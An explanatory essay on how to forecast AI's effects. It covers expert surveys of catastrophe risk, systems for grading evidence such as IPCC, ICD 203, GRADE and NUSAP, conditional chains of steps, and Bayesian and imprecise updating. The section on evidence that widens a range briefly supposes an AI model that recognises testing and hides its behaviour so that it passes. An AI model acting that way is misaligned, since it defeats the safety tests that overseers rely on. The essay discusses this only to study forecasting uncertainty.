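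Disagreement plays a much larger role here than in Karger's growth forecasts, probably because growth has a long record that keeps everyone's central estimate close to 2.5%. The use of generative AI has no such record, so people have to start from their own ideas of how it will spread. The split therefore depends on the choice of questions, and 49% to 51% does not describe AI experts in general.

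LEAP's first survey also asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress. The report initially said that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but the question had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. As the November 2025 essay pointed out, the 23% was therefore an expected vote share, not a probability. A person who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario should answer 30%, even if she is also certain that most of the panel will choose another one. The institute corrected the wording in December 2025. One of the report's authors defended the question itself, arguing that asking people to predict what the panel will say makes it possible to pay them for accuracy. Karger's survey avoided the problem by asking for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match.

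In its ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, LEAP asked experts for conditional forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the experts' median probabilities that AI causes such a catastrophe.

| By the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
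|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed that many people. As with jobs, speed doesn't explain the whole difference between the columns. Rapid progress might be more likely when companies and countries are racing each other, and the race could also add danger.

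Someone who accepts both figures for 2100 can work out how much her view of AI progress matters. If she gives rapid progress a 14% chance and treats every other case as slow, her probability of catastrophe is 0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 2%, or about 3%. If she gives it 50%, the result is 6%. As long as moderate progress carries a risk somewhere in between, her probability stays between 2% and 10% whatever she believes about the speed of AI progress. The forecasters who put the probability of extinction at 0.001 and 0.25 were answering a different question, but a 250-fold gap is far larger than disagreement about speed could produce in this way, so they must also have disagreed about what happens once AI is highly capable.

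### What a median of guesses can show

The median is a useful summary because a few extreme answers hardly affect it. Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that simple medians of many people's forecasts perform well across a range of subjects. But the median can hide a lot of disagreement. LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

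A different expert may give the median answer to each question, so comparing medians can be misleading. Suppose three experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10% if progress is slow, and at 10%, 4% and 12% respectively if it is rapid. The median rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%. But the first expert expects a tenfold increase, the second a twofold one and the third hardly any, so the median increase is only twofold. LEAP's medians for 2100 also differ by a factor of five, but the medians alone don't show how many experts think rapid progress would multiply the risk by five.

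The median and average of experts' probability estimates for rare disasters can differ considerably. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence was 5% and the average was 9%, because a minority gave very high answers. The choice between them depends on how the experts' evidence is related, as with the pooling rules above. Publishing both, along with the spread of answers, lets readers choose.

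A larger survey gives a more precise median but does not make the experts less ignorant. Grace and colleagues had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and the confidence interval around their combined forecast shrank. They attribute this to a more precise estimate of what the average researcher thought, not to greater agreement among researchers. A narrow interval also does not protect against a mistake that most of the experts share. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median forecasts of LEAP's experts were that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Asking twice as many experts would probably have produced similar medians.

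## Marking which parts of a scenario are evidence and which are guesses

A prediction that AI will lower employment may combine a test score, an extended trend, an economic theory and a guess. The final probability doesn't show how much it depends on each. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts, medical researchers and environmental modelers have similar problems, and each group has a system for grading the support for a claim separately from how likely the claim is. The grades are a rough measure of what Keynes called weight.

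| System | What people grade | Who grades it | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate) | Key findings | Teams of authors | Confidence in five levels and likelihood in seven terms |
| ICD 203 (US intelligence) | Judgments about events | Analysts | Likelihood in seven bands and confidence, usually as high, moderate or low |
| GRADE (medicine) | Certainty about a treatment's effect on an outcome | Reviewers of studies and guideline panels | High, moderate, low or very low |
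| NUSAP (environmental models) | Numbers and assumptions in a model | Panels of experts | 0 to 4 on several criteria |

### Two scales for climate findings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates confidence and likelihood on separate scales. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) bases confidence on evidence (limited, medium or robust) and agreement (low, medium or high). It gives no formula for combining them, so teams may assign different levels of confidence to the same combination of evidence and agreement.

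Each likelihood term stands for a range of probability. "Very likely" means 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, and "unlikely" 0–33%. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Someone who has no idea whether AI will raise or lower employment should instead write "limited evidence, low agreement," because 50% alone could mean either that the odds are known to be even or that they are unknown.

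Under the guidance, authors should also make each statement only as precise as their knowledge allows. If they understand a process poorly, they should describe the evidence and explain what would push the result up or down. If they know the direction of an effect but not its size, they can state their confidence in the direction. They should give a full probability distribution only when data, models or a formal survey of experts can support one.

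A finding that depends on another gets its own grade. A team may have low confidence that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030, but high confidence that programmers' work would change greatly if it did. Each key finding also needs a "traceable account," a written explanation of the evidence, agreement and any assumptions behind its grade.

It is less clear how the likelihood and confidence scales fit together. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, quote an IPCC finding that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with medium confidence. One reader might take this to mean a probability of at least 66%, which better evidence could easily change, while another might think that medium confidence lowers the 66%. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors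 to state a likelihood when their confidence is high, which leaves open what "likely" means with medium confidence. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear.

### Evidence, assumptions and judgments in intelligence reports

*Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence directive (ICD 203) that American intelligence analysts follow, defines "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. A 60% probability is therefore "likely" in an intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. Someone forecasting the effects of AI who writes "likely" without a number could be using either scale.

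Analysts also have to separate the information they collected from their assumptions and judgments. An assumption is something they suppose to support an argument or fill a gap in that information. They should explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong, and name indicators that would change their judgment. People writing AI scenarios can use these rules almost unchanged.

The rules for confidence have worked less well. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confused the two. The National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024), in a paper written in 2019, notes that the original 2007 directive required confidence levels without defining them. Most agencies agreed on the levels high, moderate and low, but not on the criteria for assigning them. All of them emphasized source quality most, and some also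 considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the possibility of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

NIU also gives an example of a combination that makes no sense, where analysts say Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow but have low confidence in this judgment. Near-certainty about an invasion needs strong evidence. A probability near 50% can rest on a lot of evidence or almost none, so a separate confidence level is most informative there.

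### Grading studies and grading numbers

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from other studies of treatments starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating for bias within studies, imprecise results, inconsistent results between studies, evidence that only indirectly addresses the question, and signs that unfavorable results went unpublished. According to *Core GRADE 4* (2025), they can raise the rating of well-conducted non-randomized studies that suggest a large effect.

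The rating also determines the wording. For a treatment's effect on a risk, *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists "reduces" for high certainty, "probably reduces" for moderate certainty, and "may reduce" for low certainty. When certainty is very low, reviewers call the effects "very uncertain."

The same evidence can support one claim better than another. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discusses trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, in which the drugs prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. Reviewers who ask only whether the drugs reduce deaths need not lower the evidence's rating for imprecision, because the whole interval is above zero. If they ask whether the drugs prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, they lower it, because the interval extends below 10. "AI will reduce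 employment" and "AI will reduce employment by five percentage points" likewise need separate ratings.

GRADE would rate most steps in an AI scenario low or very low, because no one can run a trial on the economy of 2032 and today's studies are indirect evidence about future AI. It would therefore do little to distinguish one step from another. NUSAP suits scenarios better because it can grade a model's assumptions as well as its numbers, as *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment* (Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues, 2005) found in four case studies.

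NUSAP stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are the usual parts of an estimate, such as 23 percent, give or take 5. The pedigree is a set of scores for how people produced the number. One version, which PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, includes in its guidance, covers emissions data and has four criteria:

- **Match:** A good measure of the desired quantity scores 3, a well-correlated measure of something else 2, and a weakly correlated one 1.
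- **Data:** Field data or small samples of direct measurements score 3, modeled data 2, and educated guesses 1.
- **Method:** A reliable, commonly used method scores 3, an acceptable one with limited consensus 2, and a preliminary one 1.
- **Validation:** A comparison with independent measurements of a closely related quantity scores 3, and a weak, indirect check 1.

The lowest score on every criterion is 0, given for example to "crude speculation." *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes the European Food Safety Authority's version, in which several experts score each source of uncertainty for its strength and its influence on the result. A diagram of their median scores shows which sources are both weak and influential.

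The table below uses Acemoglu's productivity formula as an example. The scores are illustrative, and a real panel might choose others. The last column comes from the simulation that used Aghion and Bunel's ranges.

| Input | Match | Data | Method | Validation | Total out of 16 | Share of variance in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | A little under half |
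| Profitable share | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Nearly as much |
| Labor saving | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 11 | About 5% |

The profitable share scores poorly because its source covers only computer vision. The labor saving has the best support, from controlled experiments, but the least influence. Adding the scores treats the four criteria as equally important. That is questionable, but almost any weighting would put the labor saving first here.

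### How AI documents mark their guesses

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the second edition, published in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act on thin evidence may choose ineffective policies, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

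The report separates evidence from forecasts when it discusses employment. It found no effect on overall employment in the early data, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. It then notes that economists disagree about how large the future effects will be. The report also lists gaps in the evidence, but it describes the strength of evidence in ordinary prose instead of on a fixed scale. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether "some signs" in a passage on jobs means stronger or weaker evidence than a similar phrase in one on cyberattacks.

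In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his coauthors tell a story month by month and mark their confidence mainly by date. They call the part up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded than what follows," partly because it was nearer and partly because they expected the effects of AI to compound in 2027. Five supplements explain their reasoning about computing power, timelines, the speed of later progress, security, and AI systems' goals. But the story is equally confident in tone throughout, so a reader who skips the supplements and notes will find a guess about an AI's motives as solid as an extrapolation about data centers.

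The year in the title of AI 2027 also needed a label. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, with the rest spread over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive after 2027.

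*Reasoning Transparency* (2017), by Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives the most detailed advice on labeling individual claims. He asks writers to state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it, such as a study they examined carefully, a study they skimmed, an expert opinion they can't assess, or only "a vague impression." A writer following his advice might say, "AI tools will double programmers' output by 2028 (60%, mostly from skimming two company surveys)." The short note in parentheses lets readers see that the 60% would be a poor basis for a large investment.

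### Five steps from software tests to employment

The chain of steps below makes up the argument that AI's progress in programming will make total employment in 2032 lower than it would have been without AI. Each step is labeled "measured" if data show it directly, "extrapolated" if it extends a trend, "derived from theory" if it follows from a stated model, or "guessed" if it has no better support.

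| Step | Label | What would change the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability:** AI can complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day. | Measured, in tests | It becomes extrapolated if the test tasks turn out to be much easier than companies' real work. |
| **Progress:** By 2029, AI can complete software projects that take a month. | Extrapolated from the growing length of tasks AI can do | It becomes measured once AI completes such projects. |
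| **Adoption:** Companies use AI for most of their programming. | Extrapolated from current use | It becomes measured when surveys and payment records show such use. |
| **Demand:** Customers do not buy enough extra software to keep as many programmers employed. | Derived from theory | It becomes measured when data show how sales and programmers' hours respond to lower costs. |
| **Other work:** Enough of the people who would have been programmers find no other job that total employment is lower. | Guessed | It becomes extrapolated if records follow similar workers for several years after they lose their jobs. |

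Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar test for the progress step. If AI autonomously completes software projects that take several weeks, planners should revise any scenario that assumes advanced AI is far away.

According to the theory behind the demand step, if AI doubles what a programmer can produce in an hour, programmers' total hours will fall unless customers buy at least twice as much software. The theory can't be used to predict how much they will buy, and cheaper computing has increased the demand for programmers before. A careful writer would therefore label the arithmetic "derived from theory" and the customers' response "guessed" until there are data.

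Researchers can never fully measure the last step, because it compares actual employment with employment in a world without AI. Economists' forecasts of lower labor force participation under rapid AI progress provide some support, but these forecasts are also judgments.

Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% probability, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. The probability that every step so far has happened falls from 80% after the first step to 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 33% (0.8⁵ = 0.328). On the ICD 203 scale, each step is on the border between "likely" and "very likely," but the whole chain is "unlikely."

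As in Carlsmith's estimate, each figure is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, so the adoption figure must apply to a world in which AI can already complete month-long projects. If each figure were instead estimated without regard to the other steps, the probability of all five steps happening could be anything from 0 to 80%.

The 33% also leaves out other routes to lower employment, such as AI replacing call center workers while programmers keep their jobs. If there is a 10% chance that employment falls by another route when the chain fails, the total chance of lower employment is about 39%.

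The labels show which step makes the 33% most uncertain. If the measured step's probability could reasonably be anywhere from 75% to 85%, the chain's probability would be between 31% and 35%. If the guessed step's probability could be anywhere from 30% to 95%, the chain's would be between 12% and 39%. A study of what happens to displaced programmers could therefore change the forecast much more than another software test would.

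Rowe and Beard describe a real chain of this kind, in which Martin Hellman estimated the yearly probability that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leads to full-scale nuclear war. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, one of which did. This gives a yearly crisis probability of 3/50 × 1/3, or 2%. He put the probability that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10–50%, based on estimates by people involved in the missile crisis. He also put the probability that this use leads to full-scale war at 10–50%. The result is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 a year.

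All of that 25-fold range comes from the two judged steps, although the counted steps also involve judgment. Rowe and Beard note that Hellman left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Adding both would give 5/50 × 1/5, which is still 2%, as long as neither counts as a full crisis like the Cuban one. If one did, the rate would double. The lower estimate of the chance that a nuclear weapon is used matters more than which crises are counted. One estimate from the time was 1%, which Hellman raised to 10% because the participants hadn't known about Russian battlefield weapons in Cuba. With the original 1%, the final range would be 250-fold.

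Rowe and Beard propose ranking probabilities by how arbitrary their basis is. Frequencies generally rank above expert opinion, and a structured survey of experts ranks above one person's intuition. When an estimate is built from a chain of steps, it makes more sense to rank each step than the final number. Only part of Hellman's estimate comes from historical counts, for example, so labeling the whole estimate either "historical" or "expert opinion" would misdescribe some of it.

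### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Adding a step to a story can never make it more probable, because whenever the longer story comes true, the shorter one does too. But people often find the longer story easier to believe. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension.

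The invasion makes the suspension easier to imagine by giving a reason for it. The middle steps of the employment chain do the same for a fall in employment. Someone who doubts that AI will reduce employment may become more convinced after hearing about month-long projects, companies that adopt AI and customers who don't buy enough software, even though the prediction could fail at any of these steps.

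Detailed scenarios are still useful because writing out each stage can reveal a step the writer had overlooked and gives critics specific claims to dispute. Someone who hears only "AI will reduce employment" cannot tell whether the speaker has considered demand for software. Printing the labels and the running product beside the story would keep these advantages and make readers less likely to mistake a vivid chain of events for a probable one.

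### What readers make of the labels

Readers often misunderstand even carefully defined terms. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, what probabilities they thought IPCC sentences conveyed. One group saw the verbal terms as the IPCC prints them, and another saw each term with its numerical range beside it. People tended to give answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, giving too low a probability for "very likely" and too high a one for "very unlikely". Putting the numbers in the sentence brought the answers closer to the official definitions and helped people tell the terms apart. The pattern was similar across the samples.

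Mastrandrea and colleagues also mention that people may interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. Readers might therefore take "unlikely" to mean one probability for a small rise in unemployment and another for human extinction. This is a strong reason to give numerical probabilities in AI forecasts, which cover both kinds of outcome.

Admitting uncertainty may reduce the public's trust less than forecasters sometimes fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a topic such as unemployment, migration or global warming, and some also saw a numerical range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty,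 but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

Those experiments concerned uncertain facts about the present, not forecasts, and a range for last month's unemployment is much narrower than most ranges for AI's effects. They suggest that a forecaster may lose less trust by writing "guessed, 30–95%" than by saying vaguely that the step is uncertain, but nobody has shown this for a long AI scenario.

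People who trust a range can still misuse it. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. They warn that policymakers may replace such a range with its midpoint, or conclude from its width that too little is known to justify acting. A 7% yearly risk would be enormous, so if the evidence can't rule it out, the width of the range is a reason to pay more attention.

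### Labels are judgments too

A skeptic can object that labeling only moves the guesswork into the choice of label. Someone has to decide whether a step is "extrapolated" or "guessed," and people who want a scenario to convince others have a motive to choose the more flattering word. The intelligence agencies' experience supports this objection, since different agencies used different criteria for the same three levels and seem to have chosen "moderate" out of habit.

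Labels are still easier to check than probabilities. If a writer calls a step "measured," a reader can ask for the data, and if there are none, the label is wrong. Showing that a probability of 80% should have been 60% is much harder. The boundary between "derived from theory" and "guessed" is less clear, as the demand step showed, so writers should state the theory and name any quantity in it they guessed. The IPCC's traceable accounts do this, and they are more useful than the confidence levels they explain.

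Mastrandrea and colleagues also recommend that team members write down their own assessments of uncertainty before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Several people could likewise label a scenario's steps separately before discussing them. One economist might call the "other work" step extrapolated because she trusts records of workers who lost their jobs when factories closed. Another might call it guessed because he doubts that programmers will fare like factory workers. If both wrote 80%, their disagreement about whether the factory records apply would be visible only in the labels.

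## Revising an estimate as evidence arrives

Someone who labels a step in a scenario "guessed" expects better evidence to arrive later, and needs a way to decide how far it should move the estimate. Bayes' rule is the standard way. It is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

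Recent work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, gives an example. The hypothesis concerns the location of infinitely many points where a certain function equals zero. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of the AI model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the points lie where Riemann thought they all do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

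Suppose a forecaster had given a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19, to a proof with AI's help by the end of the year. If she thought such an advance was four times as likely in a year that would bring a proof as in a year that wouldn't, her new odds would be 4 to 19, or about 17%.

Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago." Even if that was right about the mathematics, the advance still mattered to the forecast because it was evidence of what AI could do. A mathematician working with Claude proved the hypothesis in November. The proof doesn't show that four was the right ratio, because one outcome isn't enough to determine whether 17% or 8% was the better estimate.

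An estimate should also change when possible evidence fails to appear. If the forecaster's ratio of four came from a 40% chance of an advance by August in a year with a proof and a 10% chance in a year without one, then hearing of no advance would have multiplied her odds by 0.6/0.9 and lowered her estimate to 3.4%. She had an 11.5% chance of rising to 17.4% and an 88.5% chance of falling to 3.4%, and the average of the two, weighted by those chances, is the 5% she started with. Under Bayes' rule, the possible revised estimates always average to the original in this way. A forecaster who expects new evidence to raise her estimate on average should therefore raise it now.

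### Why two people at 50% react differently

How far new evidence moves an estimate depends on how much evidence is already behind it. A Beta distribution can describe an opinion about a success rate. It has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success adds one to *a* and each failure adds one to *b*. Beta(1,1) treats every rate as equally likely, as with the untossed trick coin. Beta(50,50) is the opinion of someone who started with Beta(1,1) and then saw 49 successes and 49 failures.

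Suppose two managers both give a 50% probability that an AI agent will complete the next tax return without help. One has never used such an agent and starts with a Beta(1,1) prior, while the other has watched many attempts and starts with Beta(50,50). The agent then completes the next three returns without help. The first manager's estimate rises to 4/5, or 80%, and the second's to 53/103, or 51.5%. The second manager would need to see 150 successes in a row, including these three, to reach 80%.

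If forecasters published *a* and *b*, or a range for the success rate, alongside the 50%, readers could tell how much three successes should change that estimate.

The second manager's caution makes sense only if the earlier attempts resemble the next one. If they involved last year's AI model, he might count each of them as a tenth of an observation. The 49 successes and 49 failures then count as 4.9 each, which turns Beta(50,50) into Beta(5.9,5.9), and three new successes raise his estimate to 8.9/14.8, or about 60%. He has to judge for himself how much to discount old evidence, just as someone using Laplace's rule has to judge which years without a catastrophe resemble the next one. AI models change so quickly that a lot of evidence can become irrelevant within a year.

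### Updating a range

Walley's 1996 imprecise Dirichlet model applies the same arithmetic to ranges. With two possible outcomes, it uses every Beta distribution in which *a* and *b* sum to a fixed number *s*, usually 1 or 2. After *n* successes in *N* trials, the probability of success on the next trial ranges from *n*/(*N* + *s*) to (*n* + *s*)/(*N* + *s*). The table uses *s* = 2.

| Successes | Beta(1,1) | Beta(50,50) | Walley's range |
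|---|---|---|---|
| No trials yet | 50% | 50% | 0–100% |
| 3 in 3 | 80% | 51.5% | 60–100% |
| 1 in 3 | 40% | 49.5% | 20–60% |
| 10 in 30 | 34% | 46% | 31–38% |
| 100 in 300 | 33% | 37.5% | 33–34% |

The success rate is the same after 1 success in 3 trials as after 10 in 30, but the range of estimates narrows from 40 percentage points to about 6. The width of the range is *s*/(*N* + *s*), where *N* is the number of trials, so for a given *s* it depends only on *N*. The width therefore shows the weight of the evidence, and the range's position shows what the evidence favors.

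Walley's model also handles more than two outcomes. An economist could count companies that cut jobs after adopting AI, companies that added them, and companies that did neither. Dividing the last group in two would not change the model's range for the probability of job cuts, but it would change an estimate that started by giving every outcome the same probability.

Someone still has to choose *s*. With *s* = 1, one success in three trials gives a range of 25–50% instead of 20–60%. The choice matters less as trials accumulate, but forecasts of AI's largest effects have few or no trials to draw on.

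### Ranges that never narrow

Martin describes complete ignorance as answering "between 0 and 1" when asked for the probability of any claim that isn't certain or impossible. Taken literally, this answer can make learning impossible, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

Suppose a person's set of opinions about an AI agent's success rate contains every Beta distribution. One of them is Beta(1, 1,000,000), under which success is initially very unlikely. After a thousand successes in a row, the probability of success on the next attempt is still only 0.1% under this distribution. For any amount of evidence, the set contains a distribution that has hardly changed. The lower end of the range of probabilities for the next success therefore stays at 0, and by the same argument the upper end stays at 1.

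Walley's model avoids this problem by fixing *s*, which limits how much weight any prior in the set can have relative to new evidence. Setting that limit is itself an opinion, even if the person setting it claimed to have none. But people who say they have no idea whether an AI agent will succeed would usually change their minds after a thousand successes, so a set of priors that can't change misrepresents their beliefs.

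Another remedy is to discard members that gave the evidence a low probability. A member that fixes the success rate at 10% gave three successes in a row a probability of 0.1%, while one that fixes it at 50% gave them 12.5%. A threshold of 1% would discard the first and keep the second. The threshold is arbitrary, and a strict one might discard a correct member because an improbable result happened to occur.

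The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes instead that a probability range from 0 to 1 is never a reasonable opinion about an ordinary claim. This seems right for AI forecasts, because no later event could show that a forecast of 0–100% for AI catastrophe was mistaken.

### Evidence that widens a range

Evidence can also widen a range, which is called dilation. Sometimes this is unsurprising, as when Keynes's imagined person learned that a quantity was 5, 8 or 9. Dilation is puzzling when the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

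Suppose an AI company knows whether its new model raised sales at a client, and an economist's probability that it did is anywhere from 10% to 90%. The company tosses a fair coin where she can't see it. The company publishes the truth if the coin lands heads and the opposite if it lands tails. Before reading the announcement, the economist gives heads a probability of exactly 50%.

The company announces that sales rose. This means the coin landed heads if and only if sales did rise, so her probability of heads must now equal her probability that sales rose, which is still 10–90%. If the company had announced the reverse, heads would have meant that sales did not rise, and her range for heads would again have been 10–90%. She knows before reading the announcement that it will replace her precise probability of heads with a wide range, and that she will learn nothing about sales.

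Roger White devised a similar puzzle in 2010 and took it as a reason to reject imprecise probabilities altogether. A person with a single probability that sales rose, such as 30%, doesn't have the problem in this form. Her probability of heads moves to 30% after one announcement and 70% after the other, which average to 50%.

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise probabilities, replied that the wider range is correct. The 50% for heads was appropriate while the coin had no known connection with sales. The announcement links the two, so someone who kept 50% for heads would have to adopt 50% for sales too, although she has learned nothing about sales. Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler added that dilation occurs only if the set of opinions leaves open how the evidence and the event are related. If every member of the set treats them as independent, the evidence does not change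 the range.

A safety test can also widen the range of an estimate. If researchers don't know whether an AI model recognizes when it is being tested, a pass could mean that the model is safe or that it hides its behavior well, and a failure could reflect a real danger or an artifact of the test. Researchers can avoid widening the range by first finding out how the result depends on the model's awareness.

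### When the right answer was not on the list

Bayes' rule moves probability among possibilities that someone has already listed. If the economist writing about office work in 2012 gave a general text predictor a probability of zero, no evidence could raise that probability, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero.

She could have reserved some probability for "something else," which the philosopher Abner Shimony called a catch-all hypothesis. Suppose that, for the biggest change to office work, she gave 50% to outsourcing abroad, 30% to specialized software, 10% to video calls and 10% to something else. After learning about text predictors, she could move 8% from "something else" to them and leave 2% in reserve. But if the first demonstration she sees of one is impressive, 8% may be far too low. Bayes' rule won't give her a better figure, because it requires the probability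 of the demonstration given "something else," and nobody can calculate that without specifying what the something else is.

Reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013, treats the discovery as a change to the list of possibilities. The probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion, so their ratios stay the same. If the economist gives text predictors 40%, the other four share the remaining 60% and become 30%, 18%, 6% and 6%. Outsourcing is still five times as likely as video calls. The rule doesn't set the 40%, which she still has to judge for herself.

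The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. Text predictors write letters and fill in forms, work that companies might otherwise have sent abroad, so they should probably take more from outsourcing than from video calls. A defender can answer that the economist first makes room for the new possibility and then, as a second step, applies Bayes' rule to any evidence it provides about the others. The two steps may be hard to separate in practice.

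The reserve should usually grow after a surprise. If 3 of 20 similar lists had missed what actually happened, Laplace's rule gives a 4 in 22 chance, or 18%, that the next one will too. After the economist's own list fails, the count is 4 of 21 and the chance rises to 5 in 23, or 22%. If she instead moved the text predictor's probability out of the reserve and left only 2% there, she would be most confident in her list just after learning that it was incomplete.

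Models can fail in the same way. Martin cites Cournot's principle, which says that a model must be wrong if an event specified in advance happens after the model gave it practically no probability. In November, the AI Futures Project was surprised by a speed-up in AI research to which its model had given a probability of up to 4%. That is too high for the principle to apply, but low enough to justify searching for a part missing from the model.

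### Naming the evidence in advance

Bayes' rule alone doesn't make people agree. Suppose the two groups of forecasters who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and 25% see evidence that both consider ten times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. The first group moves to 1% and the second to 77%. The gap in percentage points has tripled, and the second group's odds are still 333 times the first group's. That ratio can shrink only if the groups disagree about how strongly the evidence favors extinction.

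Before anyone knows how events will turn out, forecasters can name the indicators that would change their estimates. Someone who waits until afterward can easily decide that whatever happened was what her view predicted. If a forecaster writes down in advance that a certain event would raise her estimate from 5% to 20%, others can check whether she raises it when the event happens.

Her stated revisions also have to be consistent, which means her possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current one. Suppose her current estimate is 5%, and she gives the event a 10% chance and would move to 20% if it happened. She must then move to about 3.3% if it doesn't happen, and her estimate will change by 3 percentage points on average. Another event, with a 50% chance, might move her to 6% if it happens and 4% if it doesn't, a change of only 1 point either way. The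 first event is more informative to ask about, even though it probably won't happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find informative questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024). A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100, and branches into earlier events that would make it more or less likely. The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely extinction would be if a given event happened. Judged by these estimates, the tree questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

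Only eight people took part, and they were predicting how they would change their own minds. Nobody will know until 2030 whether they revise their estimates as much as they predicted. Popular questions were also an easy comparison, since people write many of them for general interest rather than to settle a dispute about extinction.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar pilot about AI that speeds up AI research. Before any real scores were available, they gave 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters several hypothetical results from tests of AI models, and asked how fast progress would become and how society would change if each result occurred. Governments can also tie plans to such test results.

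### How forecasts about AI have moved

In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. In the 2023 survey that date moved to 2047, which shortened the forecast wait from 38 years to 24. Sarma and colleagues note that the equivalent date for full automation of labor moved much further, from 2164 to 2116.

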